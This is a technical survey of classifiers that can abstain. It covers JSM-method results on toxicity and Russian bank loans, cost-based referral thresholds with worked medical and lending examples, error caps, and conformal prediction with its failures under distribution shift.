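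Buzmakov and colleagues later used toxicity data from the same challenge to compare their fewest-patterns method with the strict rule. Their method decided many more compounds but was less accurate, especially when the descriptions included rarer fragments. They suspect that this was partly because the program only approximated the smallest number of patterns. A version without the counting step decided a compound only when one of the two placements left an example unexplained, and it was usually more accurate than the strict rule. The full method therefore lost accuracy on the compounds it decided by counting patterns.

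Buzmakov et al. define coverage as the probability that the program decides a case and gets it right, whereas coverage usually includes wrong decisions too. Suppose a strict program decides 50 of 100 compounds and gets 40 right, while a looser one decides 80 and gets 56 right. Coverage in Buzmakov's sense rises from 40% to 56%, even though the looser program gets only 16 of the 30 additional compounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin.

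Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In the test set for male rats, 198 of the 282 compounds were non-toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would be right 70% of the time. The plot of the methods' accuracies for male rats has a scale from 65% to 85%, so even the best method had a modest lead over this baseline.

### Bank loans

Masyutin and colleagues tested a looser method on loans from one of Russia's ten largest banks. Their data covered 1,000 bad borrowers, 1,000 good ones and another 300 for testing, each described by 28 numbers such as age, loan amount and the ratio of payments to income. A bad borrower was typically one who fell more than 90 days behind on payments within the first year.

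Numbers cause trouble for a method that depends on shared attributes, because two borrowers rarely have exactly the same income. The program uses intervals instead, so that borrowers aged 31 and 45 share the description "between 31 and 45". For each new applicant, it works as follows:

1. It draws a few past borrowers of one class at random and finds the narrowest intervals that contain all of them and the applicant.
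2. It counts the borrowers of the other class who fall within all of those intervals, and discards the description if their share exceeds α.
3. It repeats this up to thousands of times for each class.
4. It compares the number of surviving descriptions on each side. The larger number decides, and a tie means no verdict.

With a tolerance of zero, the outcome depended on how many past borrowers the program drew at a time. When it drew one, the description built from that borrower and the applicant was so narrow that hardly anyone else fit it, so nearly every description survived and the vote was close to 1,000 against 1,000. When it drew seven or more, the description was so wide that someone in the other class almost always fit it, so almost none survived and the program refused to decide on nearly all of the 300 applicants.

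Masyutin and colleagues measured performance by the Gini coefficient, which banks use to judge how well a score ranks borrowers by risk. Take every possible pair of one bad and one good borrower, and let c be the share of pairs in which the bad one has the riskier score, with ties counting as half. Then

Gini = 2c − 1

A perfect ranking has a Gini of 100%, and a random one has zero. The score here was the number of surviving descriptions on one side minus the number on the other.

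| Model | Gini on the 300 test loans | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of attributes) | 47.4% | 74% |
| Scorecard (the same, with attributes sorted into bands) | 51.9% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 54.75% | 77% |
| Interval method, α = 0.3%, ten borrowers per draw | 56.3% | 78% |

The bank already used the first three types of model. The lead over the decision tree is too small to mean much on 300 loans. Masyutin and colleagues also tried about 350 combinations of settings and picked the best one on the same 300 loans they used for the comparison, which favours their method.

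Masyutin and Kashnitsky's *Query-Based Versus Tree-Based Classification* (2017) made a similar comparison on public credit data from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Their method reached a Gini of 0.66, against 0.58 for a scorecard and 0.71 for XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. A bank might accept a lower Gini than XGBoost's in exchange for rules its staff can read.

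Neither experiment shows that refusing to classify prevented bad loans. The Gini coefficient covers every applicant, including those without a verdict. If the program classifies no one, all scores are equal and the Gini is zero, as happened at the strictest settings in the Russian experiment. Choosing the settings with the highest Gini therefore favours a program that leaves fewer applicants unclassified. A bank would also need to know how well the program would have classified the applicants it left undecided, and the Russian loans could show that only for people the bank had already approved.

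### Concept-based classifiers in 2026

*CNC-TP* (Souissi, Boissier and Meddouri, 2026) reports that high refusal rates are still a common problem for classifiers of this family. Each rule in the paper's classifier predicts the most common class among the examples it matches, so counterexamples don't eliminate the rule. A weighted vote settles conflicts between rules, and the classifier refuses only the cases that no rule matches.

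They tested two versions on 16 standard data sets, including breast cancer, heart disease, diabetes and credit applications. One version made rules only from the most common value of each selected attribute. At its best setting, it classified 55.7% of cases correctly and 33.0% wrongly, and refused the remaining 11% or so. It was therefore wrong in 37% of the cases it decided, so refusing some cases did not make its other answers dependable.

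The other version made rules from every value of the selected attributes and classified up to 73.6% of cases correctly. As Souissi and colleagues let it use more of the attributes, up to about three quarters of them, its errors and refusals both fell. In the weaker version, errors were highest where refusals were lowest. A classifier can therefore refuse less often without making more mistakes if it has better information about the case, and not merely a lower standard of evidence.

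Contradictory cases can be far more common than the credit table suggests. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that learns rules describing how a neural network classifies cases. The program learns the rules for each class separately, starting from estimates of which attributes mattered to the network. On credit data, between 29% and 79% of cases met rules for more than one class, depending on which of three standard methods produced the estimates. On breast cancer data, the range was 13% to 25%. All of these cases would be contradictory under a strict rule, but this program uses the matching rule that was most accurate in training.

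Many of the conflicts came from rules that the program did not need. Müller and colleagues removed rules that seldom or never decided a case, as long as accuracy on the cases used to build the rules fell by less than 5%. Averaged over all their data sets, this cut the share of conflicting cases by about a third to a half and hardly changed how well the rules reproduced the network's answers on new cases. A bank that sends contradictory applications to a loan officer would do well to prune its rules this way first, so that the officer doesn't spend time on avoidable conflicts.

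## When refusing costs less than deciding

Suppose a program estimates that a patient has a disease with probability p. It can call the patient healthy, call the patient ill, or refuse and refer the case to a doctor. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a referral, all in the same unit. If correct answers cost nothing and the doctor always gets the case right, the expected costs are:

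- calling the patient healthy: pM
- calling the patient ill: (1 − p)F
- referring the patient: R

Referral is the cheapest of the three when R is less than both pM and (1 − p)F, which means

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

Below this range, a miss is too unlikely to justify the price of a referral. Above it, a false alarm is too unlikely.

A program that cannot refer should switch from "healthy" to "ill" when the probability of illness reaches F/(M + F), where the two answers have the same expected cost. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this rule to a program that either keeps a donated kidney in the standard order of offers or routes it out of that order. In the paper's main setting, wrongly keeping a kidney in the standard order costs twice as much as wrongly routing it out, so the program keeps it only if the probability that it belongs there is at least 2/3.

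The switching point is also where a forced answer costs the most, because "healthy" gets cheaper below it and "ill" gets cheaper above it. At the switching point both cost MF/(M + F), so referral can be worthwhile for some patients only if

R < MF/(M + F)

Chow's rule is the case in which both errors cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the form for two classes: if each error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the program refuses when p lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it refuses between 0.2 and 0.8. The estimate of p doesn't have to be exact, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. The range disappears once c reaches 0.5, which is the average cost of guessing at random, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any number of classes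 and any loss: the program refuses if the expected loss of its answer is at least the cost of refusing. Cost-based decisions developed separately in medicine, where *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing them.

### A patient and a loan applicant

Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a referral 2. The program should then refer every patient whose probability of disease is between 0.02 and 0.80. Now suppose a default costs a lender 60, losing a good customer 6 and a loan officer's review 3. The lender should then review every applicant whose probability of default is between 0.05 and 0.50. Both sets of costs are invented to illustrate the rule.

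| Case | Probability of disease or default | Cost of "healthy" or approval | Cost of "ill" or decline | Cost of referral | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 3% | 3 | 9.7 | 2 | refer |
| Patient | 30% | 30 | 7 | 2 | refer |
| Patient | 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | call ill |
| Applicant | 3% | 1.8 | 5.8 | 3 | approve |
| Applicant | 30% | 18 | 4.2 | 3 | refer |
| Applicant | 60% | 36 | 2.4 | 3 | decline |

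In both examples the worse error costs ten times as much as the other, so a program that had to decide would switch its answer at the same probability, 1/11 or about 9%. The refusal ranges differ because a review costs the lender half as much as losing a good customer, while a referral costs the hospital a fifth as much as a false alarm. Both ranges shrink as the cost of review or referral rises.

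| Cost of a referral | Patients to refer | Applicants to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 90% | 1.7% to 83% |
| 2 | 2% to 80% | 3.3% to 67% |
| 3 | 3% to 70% | 5% to 50% |
| 5 | 5% to 50% | 8.3% to 17% |
| 8 | 8% to 20% | none |
| 9 | 9% to 10% | none |
| 10 | none | none |

The range in which the classifier refuses to decide disappears at a refusal cost of 9.09 for patients and 5.45 for applicants. As the cost rises toward these values, the upper limit of the range falls ten times as fast as the lower limit rises. If the price of a review rises from 3 to 5, the lender stops reviewing applicants with a default risk between 17% and 50% and automatically declines them, while it automatically approves only those between 5% and 8%. More expensive reviews therefore lead to more automatic refusals of credit and, in a hospital, more automatic alarms.

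### The full cost of a referral

So far, a referral has had a fixed cost and given a correct answer. In practice it takes time, and a sick patient may get worse while waiting. Suppose the delay costs a sick patient a further 20, a fifth of the cost of a miss. A referral then costs 2 + 20p, and the range of probabilities for which it is the best choice shrinks from 2–80% to 2.5–27%. A patient with an even chance of having the disease should now start treatment at once, because calling the patient ill costs 5 and referring costs 12. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of a refusal differ from case to case, but according to Hendrickx and colleagues, most of the literature assumes a constant cost.

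The reviewer can also be wrong. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the reviewer's expected mistakes to the fee. If the reviewer errs at a rate e on sick and healthy patients alike, a referral costs

R + e[pM + (1 − p)F]

| Reviewer's error rate | Patients to refer | Applicants to review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% to 80% | 5% to 50% |
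| 5% | 2.6% to 52% | 5.8% to 31% |
| 10% | 3.3% to 37% | 6.6% to 21% |
| 20% | 4.9% to 21% | 8.5% to 11% |
| 40% | none | none |

Again, most of the loss is at the top of the range. A program that classifies a patient as ill cannot miss the disease, but a doctor who reviews the case after a refusal can. The relevant error rate is the doctor's on refused cases, which may be harder than average for people too.

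Singh and colleagues simulated refusals on 15 data sets, including credit default and hospital readmission, and assumed that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Refusing still saved money if reviewers got fewer than 18% of cases wrong. They also report that when a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 1, a review is worth paying for at prices up to 4.35. This is harder to accept, because flagging every refused case as positive would cost at most 1 per case. A review at 4.35 can look worthwhile only when compared with a classifier whose probabilities are so poor that it misses many cases it should flag, and correcting its threshold would be cheaper than paying reviewers.

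There may also be too few reviewers. If one in ten referred patients gets lost in the queue and goes untreated, the average cost of referring a patient with a 50% chance of disease rises from 2 to 6.8. Calling that patient ill costs only 5.

A refusal that nobody acts on has the same result as one of the two answers. An unreviewed patient goes untreated, just as if the program had classified them as healthy. For a patient with a 79% probability of disease, just inside the original range, the expected cost of going untreated is 79, compared with 2.1 for calling the patient ill. Unreviewed refusals in a hospital therefore do the most harm to the patients most likely to be ill. An unreviewed loan application lapses, just as if the lender had declined it.

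Giving referrals a fixed score can also make a model look better than it is. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether models that read medical images respond when the researchers remove the relevant part of the image. The paper proves that adding a refusal rule afterwards cannot make a model's responses depend more on that evidence than its existing outputs do. The rule can still raise the model's total score substantially because the scoring gives half a point for referring certain cases.

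Refusal is the safer output for a particular case, then, only if somebody will act on it in time and its full cost is lower than that of either answer. With D for the cost of delay to a sick patient, the condition is

R + pD + e[pM + (1 − p)F] < the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F

With a delay cost of 20 and a reviewer who errs 5% of the time, the hospital should refer patients whose probability of disease is between 3.3% and 22%, a range less than a quarter as wide as the original. Staff time accounts for little of the narrowing. Even if referrals took no staff time, the upper limit would be only 28%, because above that, immediate treatment would be safer than waiting for a second opinion.

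### Verdicts that ignore costs and probabilities

The JSM-method uses none of these quantities, so its refusals can differ from those of the cost rule. Suppose 3% of the lender's applicants default, and the lender knows nothing more about the risk of applicant 10, whose verdict was undetermined. The natural estimate of her risk is then 3%. At that risk, approving her costs 1.8 and a review costs 3, so the lender should approve her. A contradictory verdict can also mislead if one of the conflicting hypotheses rests on 500 borrowers and the other on two.

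The method can also give a verdict in cases where it should refuse. Applicant 9 gets a positive verdict because three past borrowers with high salaries all repaid. But three borrowers from a group with a 20% risk of default would all repay about half the time. On that evidence alone, the lender can't be confident that the applicant's risk is below 5%, the level at which a review becomes worthwhile.

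In the method's defence, the cost rule needs probabilities, which are least reliable where data are missing. Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to obtain in practice. The 3% average may not apply to applicant 10. The lender may have no borrowers like her because earlier loan officers turned such people away. If her true risk is 20%, approving her costs 12 on average rather than 1.8.

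Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, turn this defence into a theorem. Their classifier computes a weighted sum of a case's attributes and gives a positive verdict if the sum is above zero. When attributes take only a few values, as in the credit table, many sets of weights can fit the data equally well. For each new case, Horowitz and Lee therefore find the lowest and highest sums that these weights produce. The classifier decides if both sums are on the same side of zero. If zero lies between them, the data allow either verdict, much as when the rules in a version space disagree.

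In an open case, the program chooses the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an action costs and what the best action would have cost someone who knew the right answer. With the medical costs, the worst regret is 100 for "healthy", 10 for "ill" and 2 for a referral, so the program refers the patient without needing a probability. With the lender's costs, the figures are 60, 6 and 3, and the result is again a referral.

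If referral is impossible, Horowitz and Lee recommend a lottery weighted by the costs. In the medical example, the program calls the patient ill with probability 100/110, or about 91%. The expected regret is then 9.09 whether or not the patient is ill. This equals MF/(M + F), the same maximum as before, so referral is better than the lottery whenever it costs less than that. Few hospitals would want to explain such a lottery to a patient, which is another reason to make referral available.

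The theorem supports only part of the JSM-method's practice. It justifies refusing when the data leave both answers open, but only if the regret from a referral is no greater than the regret from either mistake, so the lender still has to consider losses. It also doesn't account for how common each class is. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, worst-case reasoning would mean referring every open case at a loss of 2, although calling such a patient healthy would lead to an average loss of 0.01.

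A lender can avoid both extremes by estimating the range of default probabilities that the evidence supports. If it is confident that an applicant's default risk is between 1% and 4%, it can approve the loan even after an undetermined verdict, because approval is the better choice throughout that range. If the risk could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the better choice depends on where in that range it falls, so a review is sensible.

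### Limits in place of costs

Costs can be as hard to estimate as probabilities. Few doctors could say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) note in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* that the standard theory also requires costs to stay constant. Several methods therefore decide when to refuse without using costs.

Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider (2021), in *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making*, look for the range of scores to refuse that best balances accuracy and coverage. They measure accuracy by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for classification no better than chance, and multiply it by the share of cases decided. The range need not be centred on 0.5. On 569 breast tumours, of which 37% were malignant, the best range was 0.26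 to 0.46. Refusing those cases, about 4% of the total, raised the coefficient from 0.925 to 0.98, compared with 0.951 for a range centred on 0.5.

Gandouz and colleagues chose each range using the same test cases on which they report the results, so the gains are probably too optimistic. The Matthews coefficient treats a miss and a false alarm alike, so the range's asymmetry comes from how the scores are distributed and not, as in the ranges derived above, from the greater harm of a missed cancer. Their program would call a tumour with a 20% estimated probability of malignancy benign. With the medical costs used here, that answer costs 20 and a referral costs 2.

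A hospital that knows how many cases its doctors can review may prefer to cap the share of refusals. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, prove that Chow's rule gives the lowest selective error under such a cap. With two classes, the rule refuses the cases closest to 50%. But if errors have unequal costs, these are the wrong cases to refuse. In the medical example, a referral saves 3 for a patient at 50% and about 7 for a patient at 9%, so the second patient should see the doctor first. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes an earlier method by Pietraszek that minimises costs under a cap. The paper's own method sets two limits on refusals and then searches for the classifier that ranks cases best, so nobody has to specify a cost.

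A cap on selective error sets a minimum accuracy for the decided cases and lets the number of refusals vary. Ndaoud and colleagues train a model on part of the data and use another part, the calibration data, to set the confidence threshold. They raise the threshold step by step and stop as soon as the error rate among the decided calibration cases is within the cap. If no threshold achieves this, the procedure reports a failure.

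The share of cases a classifier has to refuse can rise steeply as its accuracy falls. Ndaoud and colleagues analyse two equally common classes whose scores form bell curves of the same width. To reach a selective error of 1%, a classifier that gets 4% of cases wrong without refusals has to refuse about 12% of cases. One that gets 12% wrong has to refuse about 62%, and one that gets 28% wrong has to refuse 99.9%. A strict cap on selective error is therefore practical only for a classifier that is already fairly accurate.

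A cap on overall error can also hide a high error rate in the rarer class. If 2% of patients are sick, a program that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 2% but misses every sick patient. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) sets a separate cap for each class. Its program learns two regions, one meant to contain nearly all the healthy patients and the other nearly all the sick ones. It refuses to decide cases where the regions overlap, and training makes this overlap as small as the caps allow.

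These refusals resemble contradictory verdicts, since the case fits both classes. A case that fits neither region resembles an undetermined verdict, but Kalan and colleagues allow the program to assign it to a default class. This cannot raise either error rate, because a case outside the region for its own class already counts as an error. But if the default is "healthy", a patient unlike any in the program's data is classified as healthy. A clinic could refer these patients too and accept the extra refusals.

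Kalan and colleagues tested the method on 310 patients with normal or diseased spines, with a 5% cap on the error rate in each class. Over ten random splits of the data, its two versions refused an average of 31% and 26% of test patients, and an older method refused 35%. The error rates in the two classes were between 3.3% and 5.4%, so some slightly exceeded the cap. These rates are shares of all patients in a class, including refused ones, so the error rates among decided patients were higher. With only 93 test patients in each split, the refusal rates varied by about ten percentage points between splits.

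Ndaoud and colleagues also tried separate caps, using the records of 6,172 US defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. With both caps at 5%, their program left about 98% of defendants undecided. Among the few it decided, it still wrongly flagged 9.6% of those who did not reoffend and wrongly cleared 12.1% of those who did. At that refusal rate, only about 30 of the roughly 1,500 defendants in the calibration data would have received a decision, so a single mistake would change the measured error rate by several percentage points.

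## Refusals from confidence scores and prediction sets

The simplest way to make a statistical classifier refuse is to set a threshold on its highest class probability, as in Chow's rule. This can produce ambiguity rejections, because the highest probability is low when the classes are hard to tell apart, but it often misses unfamiliar cases.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe two other designs. In the first, a separate detector screens cases before they reach the classifier and rejects those unlike the training examples. A hospital could add one to a classifier it already owns. Researchers typically use this design only for novelty rejection, because the detector has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes. In the second design, a program learns to refuse while it learns the classes, with refusal as one more possible output. It can learn to refuse where the classes overlap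 in its training examples. Novelty rejection is harder to learn this way because the training examples are by definition familiar, so the designer has to add unfamiliar ones or some measure of distance.

Confidence thresholds miss unfamiliar cases because many classifiers learn only the boundary between the classes, and their confidence grows with distance from it. Suppose a classifier uses a single blood test and estimates the probability of disease as

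p = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

where x is the test result. The training patients had results between 3 and 8. At a result of 5 the probability is 50%, and at 6 it is 88%. If a clerk types 50 instead of 5.0, it rises to practically 100%. The patient about whom the classifier was least sure becomes the one about whom it is most sure, and no confidence threshold would stop the case.

A program that models the distribution of results in each class would assign a result of 50 a low probability in both. It has to base its refusal on those low probabilities. If it only compares the two classes, it can still give the less improbable one a probability near 100%.

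### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed, can produce both kinds of rejection. It returns a prediction set, and the user chooses an error level ε, the share of cases in which the set may leave out the true class. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into a classifier that answers when the set has exactly one class and otherwise refuses. The version most people use has five steps:

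1. Train a classifier on part of the data and keep the rest as calibration cases.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how strange a case would be as a member of a given class. It could be the distance to the nearest training case of that class, or 1 minus the classifier's probability for the class.
3. Compute the score of each calibration case, using its true class.
4. For a new case, try each class in turn and compute the score the case would have as a member of it. The p-value of the class is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases and k is the number of them that are at least as strange.
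5. Put every class with a p-value above ε into the prediction set.

Here are three invented patients, with 19 calibration cases, distance as the score, and ε at 10%.

| New patient | Calibration cases at least as strange, if ill | p-value for "ill" | Calibration cases at least as strange, if healthy | p-value for "healthy" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to ill patients only | 12 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 | ill |
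| Close to both groups | 12 | 0.65 | 8 | 0.45 | ill, healthy |
| Far from both groups | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | empty |

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call an empty prediction set a novelty rejection, because neither class fits the case. They call a set containing both classes an ambiguity rejection, because both fit.

These labels depend on ε. At 5%, the patient far from both groups has one p-value above the limit and is labelled "healthy". At 4%, the same patient gets both classes. So if a doctor lowers ε from 10% to 5% to be more careful, the program labels its most unusual patient healthy. The highest p-value, known as the credibility, is 0.10 for this patient at every ε, so it is a more stable sign of novelty than the empty set.

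*Models Based on Conformal Predictors for Diagnostic Systems in Medicine* (Ruvinskaya, Shevchuk and Michaluk, 2019) uses credibility this way for breast tumours, refusing any case whose highest p-value is well below 1. One tumour had p-values of 0.14 for cancer and 0.07 for no cancer, so the program refused to classify it. The standard rule at 10% would have correctly answered "cancer". High credibility does not guarantee a correct answer either. Another patient with cancer had p-values of 0.07 for cancer and 1 for no cancer. At 10% the program wrongly answers "no cancer" for this patient, and at 5% it returns both classes.

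The choice of nonconformity score can also change what an empty set means. If the score is 1 minus the classifier's probability, the scores for two classes add up to 1. If calibration sets the highest accepted score at 0.3, a class needs a probability of at least 70%, so a patient at 50% gets an empty set. If the limit is 0.7, a class needs only 30%, and the same patient gets both classes. Either way, the program refuses patients near 50%, so even its empty sets are ambiguity rejections, while the patient with the mistyped blood test gets a single, confident answer.

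### Undetermined and contradictory verdicts compared

Empty sets resemble the JSM-method's undetermined verdicts, and two-class sets resemble its contradictory ones, but the two methods treat missing evidence differently. The JSM-method leaves a case undetermined if it has learned nothing relevant, whereas conformal prediction keeps every class that the data cannot exclude, so too little data produces two-class sets. With eight calibration cases, for example, the lowest possible p-value is 1/9, or about 11%, so at an ε of 10% every case gets both classes.

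Applicants 10 and 12 from the credit table each differ in one attribute from the nearest good risk and in one attribute from the nearest bad risk. A conformal predictor that counts differing attributes therefore gives both the same p-values and the same prediction set at every ε. The JSM-method gives the woman an undetermined verdict and the man a contradictory one, because it compares them with combinations of attributes that several borrowers may share, not only with the nearest borrower.

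### How often single-class answers are wrong

The error level ε covers all prediction sets, but a doctor or loan officer who acts on the single-class answers needs the error rate among those. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive it from the fact that an empty set always leaves out the true class and a two-class set never does. If σ is the error rate of the single-class answers, then

ε = P(empty) × 1 + P(single) × σ + P(both) × 0

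and therefore

σ = (ε − P(empty))/P(single)

Suppose ε is 5%, and 1% of the sets are empty, 79% have one class and 20% have both. In 1,000 cases there are 50 errors, of which 10 are empty sets and 40 are wrong answers among the 790 sets with one class, so σ is 40/790, or about 5.1%. If instead no sets are empty and only half have one class, all 50 errors fall among 500 answers, and σ is 10%.

The error rate among decided cases exceeds ε whenever empty sets make up less than a fraction ε of the refusals. In the first example, 1 in 21 refusals (4.8%) is an empty set, just under 5%, so σ is just over 5%. The formula is exact if the program breaks ties between scores at random. Otherwise the overall error rate can be slightly below ε, and the formula gives an upper limit on σ.

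Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) give a more extreme example in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. A program that returns both classes for 90% of patients and the wrong single class for the other 10% meets a 90% target, although every single-class answer is wrong. They conclude that people should not use conformal prediction to pick out reliable answers, and recommend a confidence threshold that caps the selective error instead.

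The formula partly addresses this objection by letting a clinic estimate the error rate without knowing any true diagnoses. If n patients produce e empty sets and s single-class answers, the estimate is (nε − e)/s. But the clinic cannot choose the rate in advance, and some rates may be impossible to achieve. In one experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues on whether chemicals are biodegradable, the program never decided more than about 40% of the cases at any value of ε. Some refusal rates also occurred at two values of ε with different error rates, in which case the smaller ε is the better choice.

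Methods that return more single-class sets at the same ε, such as the one in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025), can therefore reduce both refusals and σ, the error rate among single-class answers. If ε is 5% and there are no empty sets, raising the share of single-class answers from 50% to 80% lowers σ from 10% to about 6%.

### Errors concentrated in the rarer class

Like a cap on overall error, ε limits the average error over all patients, so the errors can fall mostly on one class. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of death among intensive-care patients from 82 hospitals, with ε at 10%. One program's prediction sets included the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, just short of the 90% target, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so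 the program could miss most of the deaths and stay close to its target.

The figure for deaths depended heavily on the scale of the predicted probabilities. When You and colleagues multiplied every patient's odds of death by four and recalibrated, the program included death for 59% of those who died, compared with 2% when they divided the odds by four. The ranking of patients by risk was the same each time, and the overall figure stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%.

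Setting separate limits for each outcome and risk group raised the figure for deaths to 90.8%, but the classifier then returned both outcomes, and so refused to decide, for 63.7% of patients. Its apparent success at 10% came from leaving out deaths. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) warns about the same weakness in deciding which patients need no further attention. In its lung-cancer cohort, 22.8% of patients had the event the program was meant to predict. A 10% overall miss rate could therefore mean a miss rate of up to 44% among those patients.

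### The correction for a finite calibration set

The extra 1 in the p-value formula corrects, on average, for the limited number of calibration cases. As *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. It may not hold for the single set that a hospital usually draws and keeps.

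In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly recalibrated a program that recognises nine types of tissue in colon images, to measure how much luck affects the result. The program's prediction sets were meant to include the true type 90% of the time. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that included it less than 85% of the time. With ten images and an ε of 10%, the program excludes a class only if the new image would be stranger than all ten. It therefore falls short of 85% if all ten come from the least strange 85% of images. The probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, which is close to the measured 19%. With 200 calibration images, such shortfalls disappeared.

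To protect against an unlucky calibration set, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the program at a lower error level:

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2h))

Here h is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted probability that the true error rate will exceed ε. If both ε and δ are 5%, a hospital with 1,000 calibration cases has to run the program at a level of 1.1%. With fewer than about 600 cases, ε̃ is below zero and the program can never exclude a class. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the exact distribution of the error rate instead of this rough bound. With 1,000 cases, the hospital can then run the program at about 3.9%, which leaves far fewer two-class sets.

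Running the program at the lower level ε̃ guarantees only that the overall error is at most ε. The upper limit on the error rate among single-class answers is therefore still (ε − P(empty))/P(single), with both shares measured at ε̃. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues put ε̃ in the numerator, which makes the limit too low. With few calibration cases, using the lower level can even raise the limit, because it produces fewer single-class answers and so reduces P(single).

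*Conformal Tradeoffs* also recommends setting aside a second group of labelled cases to measure refusals and wrong answers directly. If a clinic has enough labelled cases, this check is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the formula.

### When patients or borrowers change

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The assumption fails if a hospital buys a new scanner, a disease becomes more common, or a lender starts to serve a different kind of borrower.

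Mehrtens and colleagues trained a program to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and tested it on images from two others. Its prediction sets included the true class at the guaranteed rate at the original clinics but not at the new ones. The guarantee also failed at the original clinics when they changed only the proportions of the two classes. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee there, but someone has to label those images and repeat the work for each new clinic.

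A more extreme test shows how little warning a program may give. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on 400 patients from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. The models were then tested on 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7% of whom had it. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 attributes, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. The prediction sets were meant to include the true class for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of patients in India, but for only 21% to 25% in Boston.

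No model returned a two-class set in Boston, so the published figures are enough to compare the formula's predicted single-class error rate with the actual rate.

| Model | Single-class answers | Empty sets | Error rate predicted by the formula | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 0% | 10% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 99% | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| Support vector machine | 94% | 6% | 4% | 77% |
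| Random forest | 80% | 20% | below zero | 74% |
| XGBoost | 47% | 53% | below zero | 52% |

An error rate can't be negative, so the results of the last two models were at least a sign that the guarantee had failed. A clinic should suspect the same if, among many patients, more than a share ε of the prediction sets are empty. The other three models refused hardly anyone, so their refusals gave no such sign. Logistic regression's prediction sets included the true class for 23.7% of patients, exactly the share it would have got right by calling everyone ill. Most hospitals should expect far better results, because with so many attributes missing, the models ranked the Boston patients only about as well as chance.

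Changes among borrowers can be milder. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) trained a model on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and applied it to loans from 2016. The model still ranked borrowers well, but its probabilities no longer matched actual default rates. Recalibration largely fixed this. Without it, a lender that reviews every applicant with a default risk between 5% and 50% would review the wrong people. However, the outcomes needed for recalibration arrive only after borrowers have had time to default.

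### Better refusal scores

Recalibration helps little if a classifier assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that decides every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a classifier is right in 80% of cases, the ideal version could decide 80% of them without error. If it had to decide 90%, it would be right in 89% of the cases it decided.

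They trace the shortfall from this ideal to five sources:

- outcomes that nobody could predict from the available information
- a model too simple for the task
- confidence scores that rank wrong answers above right ones
- too few cases to set or test the threshold
- imperfect training, and new cases that differ from the old ones

A recalibration that keeps the confidence scores in the same order can change how many cases fall below a fixed threshold. But if the program refuses a fixed share of cases, it will refuse the same ones as before. In tests on images with 100 classes, one standard recalibration method made the probabilities more accurate but hardly reduced the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks, which changes the order of the scores, reduced it most. When Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer-detection program on images from a hospital outside its training data,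 the shortfall grew because more of the program's errors came with high confidence.

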